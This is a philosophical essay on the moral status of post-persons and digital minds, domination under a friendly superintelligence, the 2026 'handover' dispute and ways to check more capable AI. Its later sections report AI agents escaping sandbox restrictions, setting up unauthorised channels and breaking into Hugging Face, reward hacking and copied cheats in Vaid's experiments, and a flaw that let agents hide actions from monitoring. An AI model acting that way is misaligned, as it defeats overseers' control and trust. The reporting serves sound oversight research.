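Morality already allows people to sacrifice others in what McMahan calls supreme emergencies, such as the nuclear accident. These are rare, and Agar is more worried about "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a large benefit. People don't allow lethal medical experiments on other people, even to cure a terrible disease, but they do allow them on monkeys. Agar thinks persons have this protection because nobody now ranks above them. Post-persons would rank above them, and might then be entitled to experiment on ordinary people, who would make good subjects because they would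 be so closely related to post-persons.

Ordinary people would probably get little in return. Rhesus monkeys have contributed a lot to research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would give a monkey an expensive new therapy while human patients were waiting. Agar therefore sees post-persons as morally needy beings whose needs would come before everyone else's. Nobody has a duty to create such needs, and people can avoid them by not creating post-persons. The victims of an experiment could not complain about the post-persons, who would be acting rightly, but they could complain about the earlier people who had created the post-persons.

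Whether this follows depends on why persons may not be sacrificed for a benefit. If they are protected because they can reason and hold each other accountable, they would keep that protection after post-persons arrived, since they could still do both. Agar considers this explanation but prefers the other one because people feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to benefit humans. But carrots and monkeys can't reason morally at all, so these examples don't favor either explanation.

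Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds another fault in the comparison with monkeys. Monkeys may well be worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only as morality allows. If morality required humans to compensate the animals properly, the animals might be no worse off than in a world without humans.

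Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left ordinary people worse off. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to create persons in a world that has animals but no persons. The persons would make the animals' lives worse but would often have rich and fulfilling lives themselves, so creating them would not obviously be wrong. Post-persons might have even better lives than persons, and any existing people who became post-persons would benefit too.

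Unlike the observer in this story, who has nothing to lose, the people deciding whether to create post-persons would be in the position of the animals. Douglas could still be right, since people can have duties that go against their own interests. But when a few people propose to create beings whose claims would outrank everyone's, those who would lose out could reasonably ask to be consulted first, which the animals could not do.

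The philosopher Michael Hauskeller rejects both halves of Agar's argument. He sees talk of moral status mostly as shorthand for differences in ability that seem morally relevant. Saying that a rock has no moral status, for example, just means that nothing anyone does can hurt it. He finds no good reason to expect enhanced people to have a higher status, and thinks creating them would not be wrong even if they did. On this view, anyone who claims that a posthuman may do something to a person has to point to the difference that makes it acceptable. Citing "higher status" is not enough, because people can still be hurt and killed however clever the posthuman is.

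In the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, Ron Sandler argues that if moral status depends on a being's own abilities and relationships, giving someone else new abilities can't lower it. A reader replied with an example about chickens. If most chickens became as capable as chimpanzees, the remaining ordinary chickens would keep their old status but might be the last to get food when it was scarce. Sandler accepted this, but compared it to population growth, which gives everyone a smaller share without wronging anyone. The comparison works for modest losses but is less convincing if ordinary people's share might fall below what they need to live. Sandler also thinks it wrong to deliberately create a situation in which some must be sacrificed for others.

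Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, goes further than any of them and argues that people should create post-persons out of self-interest. These post-persons should be morally better than people, not merely cleverer. They should resemble the best humans, such as Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who put other people's interests before his own and risked his life in 1943 to bring food and medicine to Jews hiding from the Nazis. Crutchfield argues that a being even better than Socha would not use people for experiments and might save them from climate change or dangerous AI.

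Crutchfield is right that such beings would make good neighbours, but this follows from how he defines them. Agar's post-persons become what they are through greater intelligence, which need not make anyone kinder. Telling the two apart beforehand would be difficult. Crutchfield's other main example of a moral hero is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. In 2020 an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche concluded that Vanier had drawn at least six women into abusive sexual relationships. People who had admired him for decades, including some who knew him well, had misjudged him, and they would probably find it harder to judge a mind much more complex than their own.

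Crutchfield also expects beings with higher moral status to care about a wider range of others, since humans care about more kinds of animal than chimpanzees do. That is true, but humans also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Their greater abilities let them do animals both more good and more harm, and the harm is far greater.

### Digital minds with stronger claims

Carl Shulman and Bostrom explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) why machines could have stronger claims than people even if no level of moral status exists above persons. They call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources, and a *super-patient* if its interests count for more in themselves. A super-patient is the machine version of a post-person. Super-beneficiaries are easier to imagine, because they depend on cheap computing rather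 than a higher moral status.

A digital mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain could have a thousand years of experience in one year. If it could feel, its designers might also give it more intense pleasures than any human has, or tastes that were easy to satisfy. Even if each mind had no more welfare than a person, a data centre might run thousands of them on the electricity that one household uses. The being in the food example, which turned one kilo into 100 units of welfare, could be 100 small minds who each got one unit.

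Copying would also cause trouble for institutions that depend on people reproducing slowly. If every digital mind had a vote, a candidate could win an election by paying for a million copies of a supporter the night before. A welfare payment for every new citizen would soon bankrupt any government that allowed unlimited copying. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that societies can't simply extend all existing rights to digital minds, including the right to have as many children as they want.

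"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise that might satisfy nearly everyone, in which 99.99 per cent of all resources go to super-beneficiaries (digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do) and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who only wanted to maximise total welfare would find this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might like it nearly as much as keeping everything for themselves, provided that digital minds made the world enormously richer.

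That condition is hard to meet. A share of 0.01 per cent is one part in 10,000, so total resources would have to grow 10,000-fold before humans had as much as they have today. At 3 per cent a year, this would take about 310 years. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make growth much faster, but even then the human share would need to start high and fall only as the total rose. People would also be relying on the digital minds to keep paying a share that the minds could easily take back.

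Today people are more likely to mistreat AI systems than the reverse, because people still hold most of the power. If some of these systems can suffer, copying them could multiply the mistreatment faster than any farm or prison ever has. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof suffered while they worked, there would be a 1 per cent chance that OpenAI caused about a hundred years' worth of suffering in less than four days.

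Nobody knows the probability, and it may be extremely small. A model's own reports are poor evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and its makers can train it to claim or deny having them. Precautions that require few resources therefore make sense, such as Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its deployed models, which would allow a later generation to correct some mistakes.

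But if people treated machines as if they certainly had feelings, they might give most of their resources to digital minds that felt nothing, and become poor for nobody's benefit. They would probably sympathize most with the machines that talked most movingly about their feelings, whether or not those machines had any. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think people should plan which kinds of digital mind to create before creating them, much as Agar recommends for post-persons.

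### How AI systems treat weaker parties now

We have little direct evidence of how AI systems treat beings weaker than themselves, partly because they have so far had little power over anyone. In *AI–AI bias*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues tested for a mild form of unfairness. They took human-written product advertisements, scientific abstracts and film summaries, and had a language model write its own version of each. They then asked various models to choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a language model.

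The models usually chose the item that a machine had described. With product advertisements, GPT-4 preferred its own versions about nine times in ten, while human judges preferred them only about a third of the time. The gap was much smaller for papers and films, where the humans also leaned towards the machine versions. The human judgments matter because, without them, the models' preference might just reflect better writing.

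The experiment took its human judgements from only a small group of research assistants, so the human average is uncertain. Several models also tended to choose whichever item came first, and the researchers corrected for this by showing each pair in both orders. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Preferring a style of writing is also different from loyalty to other machines, because a person who used a chatbot to write an advertisement would benefit just as much from the preference.

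The unfairness could still be serious if companies let models sort job applications or choose suppliers. Someone who wrote their own application would lose to an equally good candidate who used a chatbot, and neither would know why. This looks much more like Buchanan's exclusion than Annas's slavery. The harm to any one person is small for now, because anyone who learns of the bias can use a free chatbot, but people would then have to let a chatbot write for them to be considered fairly by another model.

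In 2025, Djallel Bouneffouf and colleagues at IBM proposed the "Shepherd Test", a more direct way to study power over weaker minds. A shepherd feeds the sheep, protects them from wolves, steers them where they don't want to go and eventually sends some to slaughter. In the test, researchers would put an AI system in charge of less intelligent agents and see whether it could care for them, manipulate them and use them for its own ends, while weighing their welfare against its own survival. Bouneffouf and colleagues regard passing as a sign that a system has crossed a potentially dangerous threshold.

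The test is still only a proposal and has no results. Simulated sheep can't suffer, and an AI that knew this might reasonably treat them worse than it would treat people. It might also treat them better if it realised that researchers were watching. A more informative test would give the AI a weaker partner that it could exploit with no apparent chance of getting caught. Researchers would then make the partner gradually less useful to see when the AI stopped treating it well.

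## Whether people would be free under a well-meaning superior machine

A machine might treat people well even if nobody could punish it for treating them badly, and people could live long, comfortable lives under it without being free. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as warning that people might never regain control once computers had it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Elon Musk has made the same comparison for over a decade and still expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", as Mills reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak found the idea attractive, saying in 2015 that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of (quoted in Luck, *Freedom, AI and God*, 2024).

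A Labrador in a good home has food, company and a vet. Its owner also decides whether it may breed, where it lives and, often, when it dies. Laws against cruelty limit what the owner may do, but people write and enforce those laws, and the dog can't complain to anyone.

### Freedom as having no master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that living under a superior machine would not be a good position for people, however kind the machine was. He relies on Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which Pettit defined in 1997 as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another party is in a position to make.

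In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a seminar at New York University, Pettit (2026) explains the parts of this definition. Interfering with a choice means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Interference is arbitrary if it is unchecked, whether or not it is unfair. A tax interferes with people, but it need not dominate them if they share control over the government that sets it. An employer who could sack someone for their political opinions dominates that person. Domination is a serious complaint only when it affects what Pettit calls basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs, so a café owner's power to take a customer's favourite cake off the menu does not make the customer unfree.

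The main rival view is that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. On this view, a slave is free for as long as her master gives no orders. Pettit finds this absurd, because the slave can do as she likes only with her master's permission. Defenders of the rival view, such as the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that the slave is less free because her master may well interfere later. This reply would also give people a reason to worry about a friendly machine. If the machine had a one in 1,000 chance of turning hostile in any year, the chance of it doing so within 50 years would be about 5 per cent.

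Pettit accepts that the likelihood of interference matters, but he separately objects to living under someone's power, however unlikely they are to interfere. The two views therefore differ most clearly on a machine that would certainly never interfere.

Pettit defines an agent as any system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. This definition doesn't require consciousness or general intelligence. His example is a team of lifeguards who just follow ready-made plans, but who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A narrow AI system could dominate travelers in the same way if it decided who could board a plane and they had no way to appeal.

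He adds that an agent has the power to interfere only if it knows that it has the means. A capable model that did not know it could disable its off-switch would not yet dominate anyone through that ability, though it could start to as soon as it found out. The possibility that a company will one day build a superintelligence is a risk of future domination. It does not make anyone unfree now, and people should worry about it in proportion to how likely it is.

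### Why kindness would not be enough

Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while another agent can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. A friendly superintelligence could override people's choices whenever it wanted to.
4. Its power would be arbitrary, because people could neither effectively contest its decisions nor remove it.
5. People would therefore be unfree under it, and have a strong reason not to build it.

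Sparrow takes the third step of his argument from the researchers he criticises, who worry about making a superintelligence friendly because they expect it to be clever enough to defeat any attempt to restrain it. Someone who thinks people could always switch it off can reject this step, but would then have much less reason to worry about whether it was friendly. Sparrow takes no view on whether anyone will build a superintelligence.

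The fourth step is less obvious, since a friendly machine might consult people before acting. Stuart Russell has proposed machines that find out what people want and help them get it. Such a machine would be more like a civil service than a king. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks a government has to be "hostage to reason". It must justify its decisions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it when they are not convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could hold hearings, answer every objection and usually change its plans in response, but people would still have no way to stop it when it refused.

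Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free of domination if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They might try to please it, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it would react. He adds that many women and many employees already know what it is like to depend on a powerful person's mood.

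A friendly enough machine might put people so completely at ease that they would show none of this behaviour. They would still fail the test if they had good reason to be afraid, even though they felt no fear. A brave slave may not fear the master despite having good reason to, and a timid person may fear a neighbour who has no power over them.

### Building in permanent friendliness

Some researchers hope for a machine that would never turn against people, because it would start out wanting to serve them and never want to change. Sparrow replies that the machine could still hurt people if it wanted to, and that for freedom, a ruler's power matters more than its intentions. People would be free only if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its wishes could also go wrong,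 because it might keep serving its original idea of what was good for people long after they had changed their minds.

Sparrow also wonders whether a machine incapable of certain wishes would be a genuine agent. Luck answers this well by pointing out that most people couldn't bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks that makes them less of an agent.

If the machine's friendliness could not fail, the risk of interference would disappear, but Pettit's separate complaint about power might not. Much would depend on who could change the machine's goals. If citizens could do so through a body they elected, they would control the machine's power, and it would no longer be arbitrary. If only the company that built it could, the company would be the master. If nobody could, everyone would depend permanently on choices made by a few engineers. A machine that nobody could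 change might be safer than one that a company could alter, but people would have no more say over it.

### God, parents and good masters

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could override any human choice, and nobody could remove God from power or look God in the eye as an equal. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should hope that no such God exists, even one who never intervenes. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would find this conclusion very hard to accept, and to avoid it they would have to reject at least one of Sparrow's premises.

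Others would accept it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in 1997 that he did not want there to be a God. The two cases also differ in practice, because companies can decide not to build a superintelligence, whereas hoping that God does not exist changes nothing. Another difference is that a perfectly good God is good by definition, while a machine's goodness would depend on training methods that its makers call imprecise. This is a reason to be more wary of the machine, but it doesn't save Sparrow's argument, which is supposed to hold even if the machine is perfectly friendly.

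Luck's own solution is to give up the first premise. He thinks people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while leaving a good ruler able to step in when that would be right. He supports this with two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps make humanity rich and decadent. People fear losing their luxuries and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the machine dominates people in it.

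This story gives Luck less support than it seems to. Pettit doesn't object to the police stopping a murderer, as long as the law controls the police. Luck needs a case in which everyone with any control over the machine wants the atrocity, so that only an uncontrolled machine could prevent it. Such cases are rare, because most atrocities have victims who would object if they had a say, and the aliens would presumably have voted for the machine to step in. The reader also knows that the machine is right, but the people in the story would see only a machine overruling them, whether it was right or wrong.

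Luck's second example is parenting. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should have some unchecked power over their children. To remove it completely, the state would have to supervise families so closely that it would destroy the intimacy children need. Gheaus concludes that a society should raise children with as little domination as proper care allows. Luck argues that if domination is acceptable in raising children, it can't always be wrong.

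That seems right, but the comparison with parents does little to support the case for a ruling machine. Childhood ends, and good parents spend much of it teaching their children to manage without them, whereas the gap between people and a superintelligence would probably keep growing. Parents also answer to others. A teacher or doctor may notice a child's bruises, and a court can take the child away, but no comparable authority could remove humanity from a superintelligence's control.

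Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Gheaus's principle that the only acceptable domination is the least that good care requires may count against a powerful machine. Under this principle, a machine that diagnoses cancer should not also be able to force treatment on patients, because it can diagnose them without that power. Luck does not claim that a superintelligence would be good for people, and he is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of ruler.

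### Power or inferiority

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, gives a different account of what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023) he argues that people object above all to being another person's inferior, which he calls subordination. Pettit's 2026 paper compares subordination with domination.

Subordination can come from being under someone's power, having less power than they do over third parties, or getting less respect than they do for no good reason. At least one of the people involved must also register the inequality. The stronger person might use the power or enjoy having it, or the weaker one might show fear, or gratitude for mercy. Kolodny thinks subordination is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is brief, limited to one part of life or easy to escape. For example, a driving instructor can give orders for an hour without making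 anyone a social inferior.

Pettit illustrates the difference between subordination and domination with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, he might not subordinate her, but he would still dominate her until the law changed. Similarly, if a well-meaning machine took no pleasure in its power and people did not grovel to it, Kolodny's complaint about subordination might not apply, but Pettit's complaint about domination would.

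A more basic reason it might not apply is that Kolodny holds that only "individual, natural persons" can subordinate anyone, and that ranking a person below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. Someone may fear the tax office, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is their social superior. If AI systems are like tax offices in this respect, nobody could be a superintelligence's inferior in Kolodny's sense, whatever it did.

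However, the comparison with a tax office may not hold for long. An AI system can have a name, a manner and a memory of past conversations, so people can relate to it much more as they would to an individual. Kolodny traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. If he is right, people might well feel it towards a machine that talked like a person and knew better than they did about everything. The case for treating machines as possible superiors would be even stronger if some of them had the moral status of persons. There is less doubt that posthumans could be superiors, because a person with an enhanced brain is still an individual who can look down on others.

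On Kolodny's view, a ruling machine that obeyed one company could be worse than one that nobody could control. He thinks citizens can avoid being subordinate to the people who run a state if, among other things, everyone has an equal opportunity to influence its decisions. If nobody could influence the machine, everyone would have equal influence over it, namely none, and its rule would not make any person another's superior. If it obeyed one company, everybody else would be subordinate to the people who ran the company. Pettit would object to both arrangements, since people would be under the power of either the company or the machine.

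Pettit's account fits a superhuman machine better than Kolodny's, because the machine could take away people's savings or stop them from travelling whether or not it made sense to call it their superior. Kolodny's account may better explain why many people would find rule by a machine less humiliating than rule by another person, and might accept it more easily.

### The dispute of November 2026

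In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the "silent consensus". OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay version of the lecture, describes this as a widespread but mostly unspoken expectation in the AI industry that humans will lose their primacy in the world. The essay gives Ball's own views, not the company's. As an example of this expectation, Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that an employee of a large AI company told her he expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

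In November, executives began to distance themselves from this idea. Sam Altman said that curing cancer in return for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought avoiding a handover would probably require the whole industry to change course.

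Three days later, Mills reported for Axios that many executives' remarks were aimed at Anthropic. Unnamed sources told Axios that some Anthropic employees agreed among themselves that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said of life-critical and safety-critical cases in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems decide how to share out resources, perhaps on the basis of human values. Mills also reported that Amodei had said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

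Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes most of his post. Amodei points out that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he writes, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and says his views on automating those are mixed.

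Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, while thezvi found the post consistent with his other public statements. Most of the earlier remarks do fit the distinction between governing and performing tasks. A machine that turns a car away from a child makes a life-critical decision without governing anyone. Sharing out a society's resources is much closer to governing, but Amodei had raised that only as a possibility. The employees could still hold the view that Axios reported, even if their chief executive rejects it.

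The companies also compete, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before. Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Their stated positions are similar, though, and in the same month Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

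Amodei's comparison with autocracy is close to Sparrow's argument, but "word for word" goes slightly too far. Some objections to autocrats concern their faults as people, since they are often selfish, surrounded by flatterers and badly informed. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines don't happen in functioning democracies, partly because their leaders have to face voters and a free press. A machine that already cared about hungry people might not need this incentive. Amodei rests his case on the objections that do carry over, which are that people could not remove the ruler and would no longer govern themselves.

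thezvi doubts that the companies know how to avoid what their leaders reject. On this view, the companies are improving their methods of control bit by bit and hoping for the best, and the only known alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI at all. That is also roughly Sparrow's conclusion, although he reaches it even for a machine that works exactly as its makers intended.

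### What people could reasonably hand over

The case for handing over some decisions is strongest where mistakes kill people who had no part in them. About 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads. If machine drivers cut that by 80 per cent, a worldwide rule that people must drive themselves would cause about 950,000 more deaths a year. Many of the dead would be pedestrians and passengers, who gained no freedom from someone else's right to drive. According to Mills, defenders of handing over control argue that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably prevent such harm better than people can.

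People who object to domination have their own reason to use machines. An official who awards disability payments may favour applicants who flatter her. A machine that applied the published rules to everyone might give applicants less reason to flatter anybody, if they could see the reasons for its decisions and appeal to someone with the authority to overrule it.

The line between governing and completing a task is useful for self-driving cars, where a passenger still picks the destination and regulators can order a faulty car off the road, but it is harder to draw elsewhere. The task of matching a donated kidney to a patient includes deciding how much a patient's age should count, which is a political question. A system that decided this for itself would be governing patients without anyone having given it that authority. If people handed over thousands of such tasks, each for a good reason,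 voters could be left with little to decide.

People can also delegate some governing without creating a master. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, which affect almost everyone with a mortgage. The government still sets the inflation target, and Parliament could take the power back by passing an ordinary law. People's freedom therefore depends mostly on whether they can still set the aim, contest the results and end the arrangement.

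Amodei recognises that building the next generation of AI is one task that could cross the line without looking like government. He wants limits on letting AI do this by itself, because it may improve faster than people can control it, but he did not specify those limits in his post. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports his view that no single decision-maker should settle how far AI acts alone, and that governments, companies, individuals and society should each decide in different cases. This leaves open what happens when they disagree, or when a company decides before the others know a decision is needed.

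In an essay for *The New York Times*, Ezra Klein asks whether Americans would press a button that made China far more powerful than every other country. In return, they would get new medicines, cheap energy and enough wealth that they might never have to work, but they could never get their power back. He says technological visionaries offer much the same bargain with AI in China's place. Some people who would refuse the first offer might accept the second because they expect a machine to be on their side, or because they would feel less humiliated by a machine than by another country. Pettit's objection applies equally to both offers. An offer that people could cancel after ten years would be much easier to defend, but only if enough of them still knew how to run things without the machine.

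## What could keep a more capable power in check

Legislators control central banks, even though few of them could set interest rates as well as the banks do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines how people control institutions that have more expertise than they do, and whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

A central bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, and its governor has to answer legislators' questions. If the bank does badly, politicians can replace the governor. Legislators don't have to be better economists than the bank's staff to do this. Their advisers can tell a good explanation from an evasive one, and anyone can compare inflation with the target.

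Judges face similar checks. They publish reasons for their decisions, a higher court can overturn them, and the legislature can change the law they apply. Courts can also limit a machine to giving advice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will reoffend, but required warnings about its limits and left the sentence to the judge. The company kept its method secret, but researchers later found that the program predicted no better than untrained volunteers. They could discover this only because people can make such predictions too.

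Removal is harder when the person in power can refuse to go. In 458 BC Rome made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military emergency. He did so in sixteen days and resigned, although he could have stayed for six months. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life in 44 BC and stayed in power until assassins killed him.

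### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost imagines a superintelligence with one limited public job, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. A constitution lets people suspend, replace or dissolve it, and requires them to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests.

| Test | Question | Rost's verdict |
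|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
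| Limited scope | Does it act only where other institutions can't? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Could society cope if it broke down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Limited scope fails because the machine's successes would keep giving people reasons to extend its job. A legislature that saw it settle fishing disputes well might give it water disputes next. In a pandemic it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because it had saved lives. Rost suggests clear boundaries that an independent body could enforce. An advisory check would probably be too weak. In 2012, for example, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed European Union law went beyond what the EU needed to do. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among governments, but it could legally have kept it.

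Resilience fails because everyone would depend on a single system. Several systems that checked one another could reduce this danger.

Rost thinks design can't repair the other two failures, those of legitimacy and non-domination. Legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can assess, and he distinguishes two ways a machine might not provide them. Its reasoning might be hidden, as with COMPAS, and better tools or disclosure could fix that. Or it might be too complex for anyone to follow, even with full access. As for non-domination, the usual remedy for an institution that dominates people, in Pettit's sense, is to reform it, but here the power would come from the gap in ability, which would remain after any reform.

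He may overstate how often people would be unable to follow the machine. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and a computer has checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof line by line. People could require a machine to justify its decisions in a form they could check, however it had reached them. This would work better for a bridge design than for a pension reform, since nobody can prove that a pension reform is fair.

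### Why the checks would fail together

Even when a central bank publishes little, its governor can still be questioned or replaced. Suppose each of three checks misses one in ten serious mistakes. If the checks are independent, one mistake in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same mistakes, one in ten does.

Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability would weaken people's checks on a machine. Publishing the machine's reasons, or questioning it, would not help people who couldn't follow its reasoning. Legislators could still vote to replace it, but they would have no good way to tell when they should. All three checks depend on overseers being able to judge the work for themselves. Comparing results with a target would also be less reliable, because a very capable machine could influence the numbers people used to judge it.

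This is Rost's most useful point because it also applies to systems much less capable than a superintelligence. For example, a company that adds a second review board gains little if both boards rely on the same monitoring software.

His claim that a proposal must pass all six tests is less convincing, because he admits that existing institutions don't fully pass them. By his own account the European Commission dominates people to some extent, and few would abolish it for that reason. It makes more sense to treat the tests as matters of degree and let strength on one make up for weakness on another. Surgeons have used anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, because patients wake up and a doctor can stop the gas. People might reasonably accept a machine whose reasoning they couldn't follow if its job was narrow, its results were easy to see and they could switch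 it off.

Corrigibility is harder to trade away, because if people can't correct or stop a system, they can't fix its failure on any other test.

### AI systems checking one another

Using machines as overseers is one way to narrow the gap between overseers and the machines they oversee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company already has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the closed environments in which it trains new ones. This approach requires overseers that are good enough to spot a problem and do not take part in it.

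AIs used to keep another AI in check might join it instead. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet. They set up unauthorised channels between themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that agents which are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and warns that copies of an agent may go wrong in the same way at the same time.

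*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent might write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

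When Vaid tested agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code. Cheating rose to 94 per cent among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission before the next agent saw it. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, but it approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated anyway. They may have copied it because they could see from it how to pass a test that honest code always failed.

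Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. In teams with one cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, about 30 per cent were cheating by the last round when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

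Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that having different companies' models check one another could help, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, which is very different from an attempt to seize power. Still, the results give companies good reason to keep rejected work away from other agents, and to accept work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

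A weaker but trustworthy system could also oversee a stronger one, for example by judging a debate between two copies of it. However, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) finds that such oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability widens. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight their research needs and how much it gets. Better monitoring tools don't close this gap if a company decides they are too slow or expensive to use.

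### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

A company has an interest in believing that its own systems are safe, so several proposals bring in outsiders, who can find things the company has missed. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for about three weeks. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

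In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists what Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs: expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require it to remove a few categories of information, such as customer data. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified, which matters because Anthropic's redactions have already kept outsiders from checking much of METR's work on how much AI speeds up research.

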